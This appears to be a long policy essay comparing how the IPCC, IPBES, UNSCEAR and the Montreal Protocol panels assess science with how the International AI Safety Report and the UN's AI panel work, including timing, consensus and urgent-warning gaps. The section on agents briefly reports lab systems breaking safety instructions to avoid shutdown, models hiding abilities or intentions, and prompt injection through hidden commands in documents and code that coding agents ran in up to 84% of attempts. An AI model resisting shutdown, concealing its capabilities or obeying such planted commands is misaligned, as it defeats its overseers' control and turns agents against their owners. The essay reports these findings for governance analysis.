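Berlin was not typical. Katharine Mach and her colleagues compared drafts with final versions in 2016 and found that government review and approval usually made summaries longer, by 17% to 53% in recent reports. In the one summary they followed throughout, authors made most revisions before the final meeting, in response to written comments. The summaries that shrank were the politically sensitive ones on which governments could not agree. Several of these researchers had helped run IPCC reports, so they had a stake in the result, but anyone can repeat their comparison. Their results suggest that approval does little damage to most findings, and the most damage to those that bear directly on what a particular government should do.

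The scientists may also be too cautious before any diplomat sees the text. The historians Keynyn Brysse and Naomi Oreskes and their colleagues argued in 2013 that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama". They attributed this mostly to scientific norms such as restraint and scepticism, which make a false alarm more embarrassing than an underestimate.

Sea level is their clearest example. In 2007 the IPCC projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century, but left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice sheets because it thought this was too poorly understood to quantify. The report disclosed the omission, but people quoted the figures without mentioning it. The next report included an estimate for ice flow, and its range for the highest emissions reached 98 centimetres.

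The IPCC does not always err on the optimistic side. Its projections of average global temperature have held up fairly well, and its best-known error overstated the danger. A chapter in the 2007 assessment claimed that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, based on a source that was not peer-reviewed. The claim never reached the summary for policymakers. Pouget and colleagues note the accusation that the IPCC makes overly optimistic predictions for the sake of political compromise, but the sea-level case shows that authors can produce an optimistic number without any pressure from governments, and abolishing line-by-line approval would not have fixed it.

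Defenders of approval reply that governments find it harder to disown a text they have approved. A government that later attacks a sentence has to explain why it let the sentence through. According to Reuters, IPCC reports carry weight partly because every member state approves them. In practice, many members don't attend, so approval means that no government in the room maintained an objection.

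Approval probably makes a finding more awkward to deny, but it doesn't oblige anyone to act on it or even to welcome it. At climate talks in December 2018, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let the conference "welcome" the report on 1.5°C, although IPCC members had approved its summary only two months earlier. The four wanted the conference merely to note the report.

### Biodiversity: wider sources and temporary groups

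IPBES, which governments founded in 2012, borrowed most of the IPCC's design. Its members agree on the scope of each assessment and approve the summary. Pouget and colleagues describe this approval as less detailed than the IPCC's, though IPBES's rules also define it as line-by-line agreement.

IPBES differs from the IPCC in two main ways. It draws on a wider range of sources, including the knowledge of indigenous peoples and local communities, which seldom appears in journals. It also forms a group of experts for each topic and dissolves it afterwards, whereas the IPCC's three working groups are permanent. This allows IPBES to take up a new question without waiting for a general review of the field. Most IPBES assessments take two to four years.

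In July 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, IPBES convened 22 experts for an online workshop on how the loss of nature contributes to pandemics. It published their report three months later, much faster than it produces its main reports. Member governments did not approve the workshop report, as IPBES stated in it. The IPCC can publish workshop proceedings with a similar disclaimer. Both bodies can therefore publish quickly if they forgo the government approval that makes their main reports hard to disown.

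### Radiation: governments supply the data

The UN General Assembly created UNSCEAR in 1955, when people were alarmed about fallout from nuclear weapons tests. Thirty-one countries now belong to it, and each appoints a delegation of scientists. The committee meets annually, reports to the General Assembly, and publishes detailed studies as annexes.

Governments supply much of UNSCEAR's data, such as measurements of radiation exposure among patients and workers, and can comment on drafts. The scientists in their delegations agree on the text among themselves, without government approval, and no diplomatic session rewrites it afterwards. International agencies use the results when they set exposure limits, but UNSCEAR doesn't recommend the limits.

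This keeps diplomats away from the wording but doesn't make the committee fully independent. Governments still choose the delegates, and critics have long suspected that countries with nuclear industries prefer delegates who are reassuring. The committee also depends on the data governments collect and agree to share, much as AI assessors depend on developers for information.

UNSCEAR is slow even when the subject is an emergency. It decided to study the Fukushima nuclear accident about two months after it happened in March 2011, and presented its findings to the General Assembly in October 2013, long after the Japanese authorities had decided whom to evacuate. Other agencies are responsible for raising the alarm during an accident. More than 80 scientists contributed to the study. They expected no discernible rise in radiation-related illness among the public, and a second study with better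 data broadly confirmed this.

### Ozone: assessments with a legal consequence

The Montreal Protocol ties assessment to action more closely than the other three arrangements do. Article 6 requires the parties to review their controls at least every four years, using the available scientific, environmental, technical and economic information. At least a year before each review, the parties convene expert panels and decide their membership and terms of reference. The three current panels cover the science of the ozone layer, the environmental effects of its loss, and technology and economics. They have a year to report to the parties through the treaty's secretariat, and governments don't negotiate their reports line by line.

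Article 2 gives the parties a way to use the reports. If an assessment shows that the controls are too weak, the parties can adjust them:

1. The secretariat circulates a proposal at least six months before the parties meet.

2. The parties try to reach consensus. If they can't, two-thirds of those voting can adopt the adjustment, provided that it has a majority among developing countries and another among the rest.

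3. The decision binds every party, including any that opposed it, and normally takes effect six months after the UN has formally notified them.

National parliaments don't have to ratify an adjustment, but it can only change the controls on chemicals that the treaty already covers. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

The parties used this procedure almost immediately. The original treaty would have halved the use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases common in refrigerators and aerosol cans, by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 the parties agreed to eliminate them by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline forward to 1996 for industrialised countries. The 2022 assessment projected that the ozone layer over most of the world would recover to its 1980 level by around 2040.

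Scientists contributed to this success by giving an early warning and, later, proof. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed in 1974 that CFCs would destroy ozone, and a British team reported the hole over Antarctica in 1985. Governments signed the treaty in September 1987 without waiting for researchers to establish what caused the hole, but the negotiators had a procedure ready for responding to proof. It arrived over the following months and helped persuade governments to move from a 50% cut to a complete ban.

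The rival explanation is that giving up CFCs turned out to be cheap. A few companies made most of them, and DuPont, the largest, had been working on alternatives. It supported international limits in 1986 and promised in 1988 to stop production. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that the United States supported the treaty because it estimated that the benefits would far exceed the costs. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and from 1990 a fund helped developing countries pay for the change.

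These explanations are hard to separate, because the science helped create the substitutes. Companies had little reason to finish developing an expensive replacement until they expected governments to restrict the original. Edward Parson, who wrote a history of the ozone negotiations, gives much of the credit to the technology panel. Its members included engineers from the industries that used the chemicals, and the panel kept finding that users could reduce their use faster than governments had assumed.

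Methyl bromide, a pesticide that also destroys ozone, is a rough test of how much substitutes matter. The same treaty and panels dealt with it, but some farmers had no good alternative. Industrialised countries were supposed to stop most uses in 2005, yet the United States continued to obtain exemptions for about a decade. This suggests that governments relied on the science to decide what to try to ban, but that their speed in doing so depended largely on the substitutes available. A government that wanted to restrict a dangerous AI model might have no equivalent replacement to offer its users.

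Since 1992, the parties have also invited the ozone panels' co-chairs to report significant developments at annual meetings, between the panels' main reports. In May 2018, a journal paper reported an unexpected rise in emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, since about 2012. Government delegates discussed the finding that July, and in November the parties asked the panels to investigate. Six months from publication to a formal decision is quick for these bodies, but the rise had gone unreported for about six years. Later studies traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell sharply.

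### The four compared

| | IPCC | IPBES | UNSCEAR | Montreal Protocol panels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who commissions the work | Member governments | Member governments, after inviting requests | The UN General Assembly gives a standing mandate; the committee plans its studies | The parties to the treaty |
| Who writes | Unpaid experts, mostly nominated by governments and observer organisations | Experts in a temporary group for each topic | Scientists from national delegations and other experts | Expert panels, including industry specialists |
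| Who approves | Governments approve the summary line by line and accept the chapters | Governments approve the summary and accept the chapters | The committee's scientists | The panels themselves |
| Who receives the result | Governments and the UN climate talks | Governments and the biodiversity treaties | The UN General Assembly | The parties, who can tighten controls |
| How long it takes | Five to seven years for a full cycle | Usually two to four years | Often several years for a detailed study | A full assessment at least every four years |
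| Procedure for urgent findings | None | None, though a workshop report can appear within months without approval | None | No alarm, but co-chairs can raise significant developments at annual meetings |

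## How the two international assessments of AI work

Governments have less say over the text of the two international AI assessments than over the climate panel's reports. Governments asked for the International AI Safety Report and nominate experts to comment on drafts, but they don't approve the summary. At the UN, governments vote on who joins the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI but have no say over the wording of its reports. The ozone panels work in much the same way, except that the governments reading their reports can tighten an existing treaty.

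### The International AI Safety Report

The leaders who met at Bletchley Park in November 2023 mandated this assessment. They wanted a common evidence base for decisions about general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task. The UK government chose Yoshua Bengio to chair the work, and his team released an interim version in May 2024. The first full report followed in January 2025, ahead of a summit in Paris, according to the UK government's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*.

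The report's writing team has just over 30 members. The often-cited figure of more than 100 experts includes advisers and other contributors. Bengio and colleagues say the writers "jointly had full discretion" over the text, but also that the chair has "ultimate responsibility" for it. Presumably the writers settle most questions among themselves and Bengio, as chair, decides when they can't.

Giving Bengio the final say makes the report faster to finish and harder for a government to weaken, but it also ties the report's reputation to his. He has warned publicly that AI could cause a catastrophe, so a sceptical minister might suspect that the report favours his views. The choice of contributors offers some protection against this. Sayash Kapoor, who is in the writing group, and Arvind Narayanan, a senior adviser, are known for arguing that AI is a "normal technology" whose effects will arrive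 gradually.

Governments and international organisations nominate the members of the advisory panel. The members give only technical feedback, which the writers incorporate "where appropriate". A nominee from Saudi Arabia or China can therefore object to a paragraph but can't hold up publication until it is removed. The 2026 report lists nominees from 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN. The United States is not one of those countries, although the writers thank companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI for reviewing the report. The American government would find it easier to disown this report than one its own delegates had approved line by line.

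The 2026 edition covers fewer risks than the first. Bengio and colleagues restricted it to "emerging risks", which arise from the most capable systems, and dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. They did this partly to avoid duplicating the UN Panel's work. They also added scenarios and forecasts based on research by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute, which should help readers plan for several possible futures.

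### Unreviewed sources and recorded dissent

The early editions accept some work that has not been peer-reviewed, because excluding it all would leave out much of what scientists know about recent models. To be accepted, this work should make an original contribution, engage with earlier research, explain its methods and limitations, and deal fairly with likely objections. In the 2025 report's reference list, an asterisk marks work published by an AI company and preprints with at least half their authors from such companies. Readers can then see how much of a claim depends on what developers have chosen to disclose.

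This is a sensible compromise, but the standards require judgement, and an asterisk can't correct for results that a company has withheld.

The 2024 interim report also recorded a dissent from Ireland's nominee, who thought its language could suggest that humanity's outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, which might weaken its effect on policymakers. The nominee objected to the tone rather than to any particular fact. Printing the objection had little downside for the writers, and it showed other governments that they could disagree in public without blocking the report. At the IPCC, a government that dislikes a passage can press for its removal, and readers of the final summary may never learn that there was a dispute.

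### Key Updates and the 2026 edition

The International AI Safety Report added shorter Key Updates in 2025 because a yearly report was too slow. The first, in October, covered new capabilities and what they meant for risk. The second, in November, covered technical safeguards and risk management. Both were still written for a general audience, but they came out a few months before the next full report.

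The second full report came out on 3 February 2026, about two months after its December cut-off for evidence. That is a short delay for a scientific assessment. But Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, so the main report on the most capable AI systems did not cover the model that worried governments most that spring.

The report's future depends heavily on Britain's support, more than on any other country's. Britain commissioned the series, the Crown owns the copyright, and the UK's AI Security Institute shares the secretariat with Mila. A summit gave the report its mandate, but summits have no budgets of their own to fund it.

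### The UN Panel's mandate

The UN Panel has a firmer legal basis. In a resolution, the General Assembly told it to produce assessments "synthesizing and analysing existing research" on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. The Panel therefore runs no tests of its own, and the resolution gives it no right to demand data from companies or governments. It may set up working groups and consult outside experts informally.

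The mandate covers only the "non-military domain", so the Panel's *Preliminary Report* excludes autonomous weapons and the military aspects of the malicious use of chemical and biological technology. This boundary will sometimes be awkward, because a model that can break into a hospital's network can probably also break into an army's, and the Panel is allowed to discuss only the attack on the hospital.

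The resolution also sets rules for membership:

- The 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity.

- No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and none may work for the UN.

- Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, and members must keep doing so after their appointment.

- The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country.

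The rules require people to disclose conflicts of interest but don't automatically exclude anyone who has one. That is probably unavoidable, because so many experts in the field work or have worked for AI companies.

Funding is a weaker point for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. In its resolution, the General Assembly asks the Secretary-General to support the Panel "within existing resources" and encourages voluntary donations, which must be public. The Panel names its donors as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund. Three governments and a private fund are a narrow base for a body meant to serve 193 countries. The General Assembly may also reconsider the Panel's terms when it reviews UN digital policy in the session that opens in September 2027, before the current members finish in February 2029.

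### How the members were chosen

After an open call, UN Secretary-General António Guterres recommended 40 people. They came from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The General Assembly voted on the whole list at once in February 2026, so no country could reject one person without voting against the other 39.

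The vote was 117 in favour and two against (the United States and Paraguay), with two abstentions (Tunisia and Ukraine). The other 72 member states did not record a vote. The Republic reported that America's allies in Europe and Asia supported the list. The United States had requested the vote, whereas no country had forced one on the resolution that created the Panel six months earlier.

The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026) records several objections. The American delegate called the Panel and the associated Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", and opposed attempts to regulate technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. The Panel's mandate gives it no power to regulate, so this is better understood as an objection to where its reports might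 lead. Despite the American objection, two Americans sit on the Panel, as do two people from China.

Ukraine supported the Panel but abstained because of the expert Russia had nominated. Its delegate said this person had close links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank, and might have a conflict of interest. The disclosure rule was meant to deal with such cases, but a government that distrusts a nominee is unlikely to be satisfied by the nominee's own disclosure.

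Britain voted in favour and made what I think was the most practical request.

It urged the members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle differences of opinion, and to publish those procedures. The Preliminary Report describes the meetings, the staff and the members' promise not to take instructions from any government, but it says little about these procedures and gives no rules for choosing evidence or settling disputes.

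### A report in three months

The members first met in March 2026 and released the Preliminary Report on 1 July. They held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. According to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations, Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who co-chairs the Panel with Bengio, said at the launch that the members had written the report in about a month and a half, using figures up to May.

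The Panel describes the report as a "broad consensus" and does not expect any member to endorse every point. Ressa called it "the minimum we all agree on" and "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". A claim that a few members reject could appear in a broad consensus but not in a minimum that everyone accepts. The Panel's written disclaimer is the safer guide, but it doesn't identify who disagreed or about what, so readers can't tell whether 30 or 40 members supported a given sentence.

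Ressa's description is still evidence of how the drafting went. She said that the most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation, and that the members did not "drift toward the most alarming claim". If so, the report probably understates the concerns of its more worried members. It may also overstate the concerns of the calmest ones, although she didn't mention this.

Because the Panel worked quickly, its report contains some mistakes. The executive summary claims that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945, but a later chapter says roughly 60%, for the United States only, compared with 1940. The Panel also cites a 2017 study of a programme that gave children laptops as evidence of gains from AI tools in schools. Neither error affects the findings about dangerous capabilities, but a longer review would probably have caught both. The Panel calls the report a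 foundation for "wider consultation with external experts", whereas the International AI Safety Report is published after outside consultation.

Like the other report, this one relies on much more than peer-reviewed research. Its 386 references include preprints, news stories and AI companies' web pages. The Panel relies on accounts by Anthropic and Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, for the flaws that recent models found in widely used software. One of the flaws had gone unnoticed for 27 years, and Mozilla's security fixes rose from 20 to 30 a month in 2025 to 423 in April 2026. Mozilla's figures are better evidence than a developer's praise of its own model because Mozilla had to repair the flaws, but it was also working with Anthropic's model and is not disinterested.

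### What the Panel found about agents

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* warns mainly that current safeguards can't keep pace with AI's capabilities. The Panel thinks this matters most for AI agents, which it treats as a "step change" because they act in the world instead of just producing text.

It gives several reasons to doubt that people can reliably control AI agents. Systems in laboratory tests have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Scientists cannot guarantee that an agent will follow its instructions, and they have no reliable way to detect a model that is hiding its abilities or intentions. Attackers can also turn agents against their owners. In one set of tests, attackers hid commands in documents and code that AI coding agents would read, and got the agents to run the commands in up to 84% of attempts.

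The Panel is unconvinced that having a person review an AI agent's work, whether at the end of a process or at every step, automatically improves the outcome. It would use people mainly where a task is uncertain, depends on context, involves an ethical judgement, or can't yet be checked automatically. It also notes that nobody has defined "human oversight" in a measurable way, with clear expectations about when a person must intervene and whether the action can be reversed. Without such a definition, a government that requires oversight can't tell whether it is happening.

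The laboratory results show that these failures can happen, but they are much weaker evidence of how often they happen in ordinary use, since researchers often design such tests to provoke bad behaviour. The Panel's evidence on AI that speeds up AI research is also mixed. On one set of research engineering tasks, agents beat human experts on tasks of up to two hours, but their success rate fell on tasks of eight hours. The Panel treats these results as a minimum for what current models can do, because models have improved since then.

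At the launch, Bengio went further than the report by describing a scenario in which AI designs better AI, which then designs something better still. He said that some people in companies expected this within 18 months to two years, but that he was agnostic about the date. This was reasonable for a scientist to say, but a journalist could easily have mistaken it for a finding of all 40 members.

### What the Panel found about evaluation

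The Panel considers evaluation underdeveloped even in rich countries. The companies being tested design most of the methods, and AI has no equivalent of the independent assessment that drugs and aircraft must pass. Many tests have become too easy. On one deliberately difficult exam of 2,500 questions, the best score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. Some newer methods look inside a model for signs of dishonesty, but outsiders can't use them on a private model unless its developer grants deeper access.

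The Panel also wants testers to examine the whole deployed system, including its tools, surroundings and users, instead of the model alone. This would bring tests closer to real conditions but make them more expensive and harder to compare.

The Panel's most distinctive contribution concerns countries that don't build frontier models. Most governments, including many in advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess these models. Tests done abroad are an imperfect substitute, because models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data than in English. A safeguard that passes an accurate test in Britain may therefore still fail in East Africa, where, as the Panel points out, a scam might involve mobile money and a local language.

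### Gaps, next steps and the line against advice

Section 4 of the report lists areas in which the Panel can't yet draw confident conclusions. The two economic ones are whether gains on individual tasks will add up to growth across an economy and what will happen to jobs. The others include AI's environmental effects, its supply chain, its long-term influence on people and societies, and whether existing rules work.

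The gap that matters most for urgent warnings concerns the malicious use of chemistry and biology. Studies suggest that AI is reducing the expertise needed to develop biological agents, but the Panel writes that the extent of this risk, and the conditions in which it could lead to a deliberate pandemic, "remain poorly understood". A leader alerted to a model's biological skills would therefore have little settled science to compare the alert with.

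The Panel planned further briefs on the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance, and possibly on uses of AI in space, courts and financial markets. It said that it might cover other subjects, and its brief of 21 September was about loss of control, which wasn't on the list. The members had evidently been willing to change their plans after the Hugging Face breach in July. The Panel also "stands ready to take on new tasks as set by Member States". Governments can't edit its findings, but they can influence which subjects its 40 part-time members have time to study.

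The Panel doesn't always keep to its rule against recommending policy. It calls agentic AI a change that "demands action", identifies the "most urgent governance shift required" for protecting democracy, and describes a UN platform for discussions with AI companies as "one promising option", which is awkward in a report by a UN body. Yet when an Al Jazeera reporter asked why the Panel hadn't recommended an international organisation to examine models before release, Bengio replied that recommendations weren't its role. The members seem to have expressed fairly strong views about the general direction of policy but avoided endorsing specific institutions and rules, with the UN platform as a partial exception.

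An AFP reporter asked the co-chairs whether it was a limitation that the Panel couldn't tell governments what to do. She said that the IPCC had also mostly explained the science thirty years ago, that this hadn't worked, and that many of its experts had since told governments what to do. Bengio answered that truth and preferences are different, and that mixing them distorts the truth. He cited the political wrangling over IPCC summaries and said that people who had seen it had advised the Panel to separate the two completely. His answer explains why governments might believe the Panel, but it doesn't show that they will act on its findings, which was the reporter's point.

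### Two reports that overlap

A minister who hears the same warning from both reports should not count it twice, because the reports are not fully independent. Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other, and two more members of the UN Panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, are senior advisers to the International AI Safety Report. The UN Panel also cites that report repeatedly, including for its account of the evidence dilemma and its claim that assurance about safety depends largely on developers' goodwill.

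The agreement between the two reports is still some evidence for their shared findings, because the Panel's members come from 37 countries and most had no role in the earlier report. Ressa said that differences between nations had not been the hardest part of the work. But the two groups mostly read the same studies, and if those studies are wrong, both reports will be wrong.

The clearer benefit of having two reports is that they come out at different times. The July report had a section on Mythos Preview, which the February report did not cover.

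### Who receives the reports

| Document | Released | Meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Interim International AI Safety Report | May 2024 | AI summit in Seoul, May 2024 |
| First full report | January 2025 | AI summit in Paris, February 2025 |
| Two Key Updates | October and November 2025 | None |
| Second full report | February 2026 | AI summit in New Delhi, February 2026 |
| UN Panel's Preliminary Report | July 2026 | Global Dialogue in Geneva, July 2026 |
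| UN Panel's brief on loss of control | September 2026 | Gathering of world leaders at the UN in New York |
| UN Panel's first comprehensive report | Due in 2027 | Global Dialogue in New York, May 2027 |

The summits give the International AI Safety Report an audience of ministers and heads of government, but each host sets the agenda. Bletchley was a "safety" summit, Paris an "action" summit and New Delhi an "impact" summit. In his foreword to the 2026 report, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw linked safety to inclusion and to fair access to computing power and data. Those are legitimate concerns for India, but much of the report covers a different subject, dangerous capabilities.

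The Seoul summit produced the most concrete results. Ministers agreed to work on common thresholds for severe risks, and 16 companies promised to publish frameworks for managing them. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated such documents in 2025. Officials and companies had been negotiating the Seoul commitments for weeks when the interim report appeared, four days before the summit, so the report can't have been the main reason for them, though it may have made them easier to defend.

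At the Paris summit, the American vice-president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. The United States and Britain declined to sign the final statement. Britain had paid for much of the scientific work behind the report presented there, so a country that sponsors the science may still not want the summit's agreement.

### The General Assembly and the Global Dialogue

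The UN Panel's co-chairs gave one of their updates to the General Assembly on 19 June 2026. Annalena Baerbock, the Assembly's president, opened the session (United Nations, 2026). Bengio later said governments had asked many questions about the concentration of power and about how countries without their own models could keep some control.

The main audience for the Panel's report is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments, companies, researchers and others. The Dialogue opened formally on 25 September 2025, according to IISD's *UN Drives Global Cooperation on AI Governance*. Each meeting lasts up to two days and includes a presentation of the report. The resolution deliberately leaves the politics to the Dialogue, and Ressa told reporters that "the prescribing happens next week in Geneva".

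Governments had five days between the report's release and the Geneva meeting. At launch, the full text was available in English and French, but only the executive summary was available in Arabic, Chinese, Russian and Spanish. The resolution doesn't require the first Dialogue to decide anything. Its two co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, write a non-binding summary of the discussion.

Governments will negotiate later, when the co-chairs of the 2027 Dialogue consult them on "common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance. The results will feed into the General Assembly's review of digital policy. It could therefore take a year or more for a finding from July 2026 to influence a text that governments have agreed on, and that text would probably not be binding.

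Guterres made a more modest claim for the report at its launch, saying "We can no longer say we did not know" (UN News, 2026). Sending the report to every government does make ignorance a poor excuse, but it doesn't mean that a president has read it or that anyone in the president's office is responsible for responding.

### Neither body has a written route for urgent findings

The UN resolution contains no urgent procedure, and neither the Preliminary Report nor the 2026 International AI Safety Report describes one. Each body has a faster publication format (thematic briefs and Key Updates, respectively), but both are addressed to everyone.

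Suppose a Panel member learned that an unreleased model could help a novice make a dangerous virus. The member could tell the co-chairs, who could telephone a government or the Secretary-General. The resolution doesn't forbid this, but there are no rules on how sure they would have to be, whether the other members would have to agree, or which government to call first. A company that had shared the information in confidence might object, and the official who answered would have to decide whether the co-chairs were speaking for the Panel or only for themselves.

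The Panel's members could write such rules themselves, since the resolution leaves their working methods largely to them. They would still depend on others to discover a new danger, because both bodies review existing research. The first person to notice it would most likely work for a developer or a national testing institute, and the resolution does not require either to tell the Panel.

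## Design choices for an AI assessment body

Proposals for an AI assessment body made between 2023 and 2025 contained little about urgent warnings. They differed on who should control the text, how much of AI it should cover, what evidence the writers could use, whether they should discuss policy, and who should host the work. These choices still affect how quickly a finding could reach a government and whether officials would believe it.

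### Four proposals

In *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)*, Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues (2023) called for a scientist-led body, inspired by the IPCC, with no power to regulate. The group included Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, as well as Mustafa Suleyman and Dario Amodei, who both ran AI companies at the time. Their panel would cover only safety and security, assessing what AI systems could do, how fast they were improving, and when they might reach particular technical milestones. The group left funding, governance and international support for later discussion, although those are probably the hardest parts of founding such a body.

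Pouget and colleagues proposed a slow UN report and a yearly report on advanced AI, each with a different host. The plan came out of a workshop in July 2024, and not all of the 24 co-authors agreed with every point.

*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) proposes a single UN body intended to combine speed and political support. A committee of 15 to 20 experts would write a yearly report, four working groups of similar size would supply the material, and a council of 40 member states would approve the report.

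Before the UN Panel existed, Bommasani proposed that scientists work toward agreement on the evidence through NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, rather than through a government body. NeurIPS drew more than 16,000 people in 2024. He thinks the International AI Safety Report gathers evidence well, but that nobody has the job of getting scientists to agree on what it means. NeurIPS could start with a standing working group, a special track for papers, and public debates with surveys of researchers before and after the conference.

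| Proposal | Who controls the text | Scope | Host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suleyman and colleagues, 2023 | Scientists | Safety and security | A new organisation |
| Pouget and colleagues, 2024: UN report | Scientists and governments | Many risks and benefits | The UN |
| Pouget and colleagues, 2024: yearly report | Independent scientists | Risks from advanced AI | Another international organisation |
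| Morse and colleagues, 2025 | Experts, though two-thirds of a council of states can amend | Risks, impacts, access and development | The UN |
| Bommasani, 2025 | Researchers | Technical questions that policy depends on | NeurIPS |

### Government approval or scientists' control

Pouget and colleagues wanted governments to help write the UN's report because they thought the negotiation itself would be useful. Officials who argue over a text learn the evidence, and many of them meet again in other negotiations. But Pouget and colleagues conceded that an IPCC for AI might be too ambitious, since later bodies modelled on the IPCC have not had the same influence and the IPCC itself has become more politicised.

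Suleyman and colleagues, by contrast, hoped that governments would trust the panel because its experts came from around the world and had no policy to defend.

Morse and colleagues suggested a compromise in which any state on the council could add a footnote of dissent, but changing the experts' wording would take a two-thirds majority, or 27 of the 40 states. This would stop a single government from deleting an inconvenient graph, as it effectively can when a text needs consensus. They also argued that a yearly report leaves too little time for governments to reach consensus.

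The proposed rules may have a loophole. The council would also approve the finished report by a two-thirds vote, so 14 states voting together could withhold approval and might use that threat to win changes they couldn't win by amendment. The experts' text would be the default, and if that means the text stands when a vote fails, most of the danger is removed. The rules would need to specify beforehand whether it does.

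Urgent findings need a different rule because the council would meet only three times a year. Under this proposal, a working group could publish a special report as a preliminary draft as soon as its own members approved it. Having both rules seems right, because government approval is worth some delay for a report that people will cite for a year, but not for a finding that somebody has to act on this week.

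### How old the evidence is when someone reads it

If a body publishes once a year and stops accepting evidence two months before publication, as the International AI Safety Report did in 2026, its newest evidence is two months old when the report comes out and 14 months old just before the next one. If people read the report at a steady rate through the year, that evidence is eight months old on average when they read it.

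Suppose the length of task that AI models can complete doubles every four months. Eight months is two doublings, so the average reader learns about models that could handle tasks only a quarter as long as today's models can. After 14 months, or three and a half doublings, those tasks are only about one-eleventh as long.

| Time between reports | Age of newest evidence when read (average, maximum) | Doublings, if every 4 months | Doublings, if every 7 months |
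|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 5 months, 8 months | 1.3, 2 | 0.7, 1.1 |
| 1 year | 8 months, 14 months | 2, 3.5 | 1.1, 2 |
| 6 years | 38 months, 74 months | 9.5, 18.5 | 5.4, 10.6 |

If the length of tasks that AI models can complete doubles every four months, it would double 18 times during a six-year cycle like the IPCC's, and the two months before publication would add half a doubling. Eighteen doublings would take the length from one hour to 262,144 hours, more than a century of full-time work. This isn't a credible forecast, but it shows that a body on that schedule couldn't say much of use about particular models.

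The doubling figure refers to the time horizon, which measures tasks, usually in software, by the hours a skilled person would need to do them. A model with a two-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for two hours itself, and it isn't twice as dangerous as a model with a one-hour horizon.

Four months is also the fast end of the four-to-seven-month range that the UN Panel cites. Testers have revised their estimates sharply within months, and the current tests are too easy to show which estimate is right.

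A six-year cycle is still too slow, since it spans about ten doublings even on the slower estimate. The case against a yearly report is weaker. If the doubling time is seven months, the average reader is only about one doubling behind, and some findings go out of date slowly regardless. For example, it could remain difficult for years to tell whether a model is hiding its abilities.

Morse and colleagues propose that each working group report every six months. Participants at the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe generally thought that new evidence should also prompt an update to a risk estimate, regardless of the schedule. A much more capable model or a new kind of attack might be enough. But a body with no fixed schedule has to defend its timing, and a company that dislikes a finding can ask why it was published the week before a launch.

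Setting up a new body takes time too. The IPCC took nearly a decade to launch and another two years to publish, according to *How the global community can come together to understand AI’s risks*. The UN moved faster with AI. Governments agreed to create the Panel in September 2024, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*, and its first report came out 22 months later. Even so, 22 months is more than five doublings on the four-month estimate, so the designers had to plan for models they had not seen.

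### Does consensus hide extreme risks?

Critics of the IPCC argue that a group seeking consensus will concentrate on outcomes it can quantify, because those are easier to agree on, and will omit or play down extreme possibilities. Bommasani accepts this criticism and adds that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks. Participants in the workshop on risk modelling made the related complaint that the IPCC has tended to understate the pace of climate change compared with the upper range of its models.

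A consensus statement could hide a minority's serious concern even if everyone acts in good faith. In an invented example, twenty experts estimate the chance that a new kind of model will cause a catastrophe within a year. Fifteen say 1% and five say 20%. The median is 1% and the average is nearly 6%, but the only statement all twenty can sign is that the chance is at least 1%. A minister who reads that statement won't learn that a quarter of the experts put the chance at 20%, and might reasonably want to hear from those five first.

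An assessment body can report the range of views instead of a single agreed line. Morse and colleagues propose that their expert committee include "all credible positions", partly because this would make it easier to finish a report on time. Bommasani suggests using surveys and calibrated terms for uncertainty, and recording dissent. Jackson and colleagues recommend building several risk models on different assumptions, because differences between their results show which assumptions matter most. Even when two models give very different estimates of the damage from an attack, they may identify the same defence as the most helpful, which is often what a government needs to know.

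Reporting the range of expert views has its own problems. Someone must decide which positions are credible, so people argue about whose views to include instead of how to word a finding. A company could fund a few respectable dissenters to make a well-supported finding look contested. Surveys count opinions without weighing the reasons for them, and researchers who work on dangerous capabilities may be more worried than most because they know more, or because worried people choose that job. A government can also pick whichever end of a 1% to 20% range suits it.

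These are reasons to publish the arguments and the number of experts behind each position, not to go back to presenting a single position. The critics are right about findings where the evidence is thin and the possible harm is large. They are less persuasive about established facts, such as whether a model completed a test, where a list of views would only create doubt.

Scientists who disagree about a risk can sometimes agree on how to measure it. Bommasani gives the example of models whose weights anyone can download. Experts differ on how dangerous these models are, but broadly agree that the right measure is the harm they add beyond what people could already cause without them.

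### All of AI or only frontier risks

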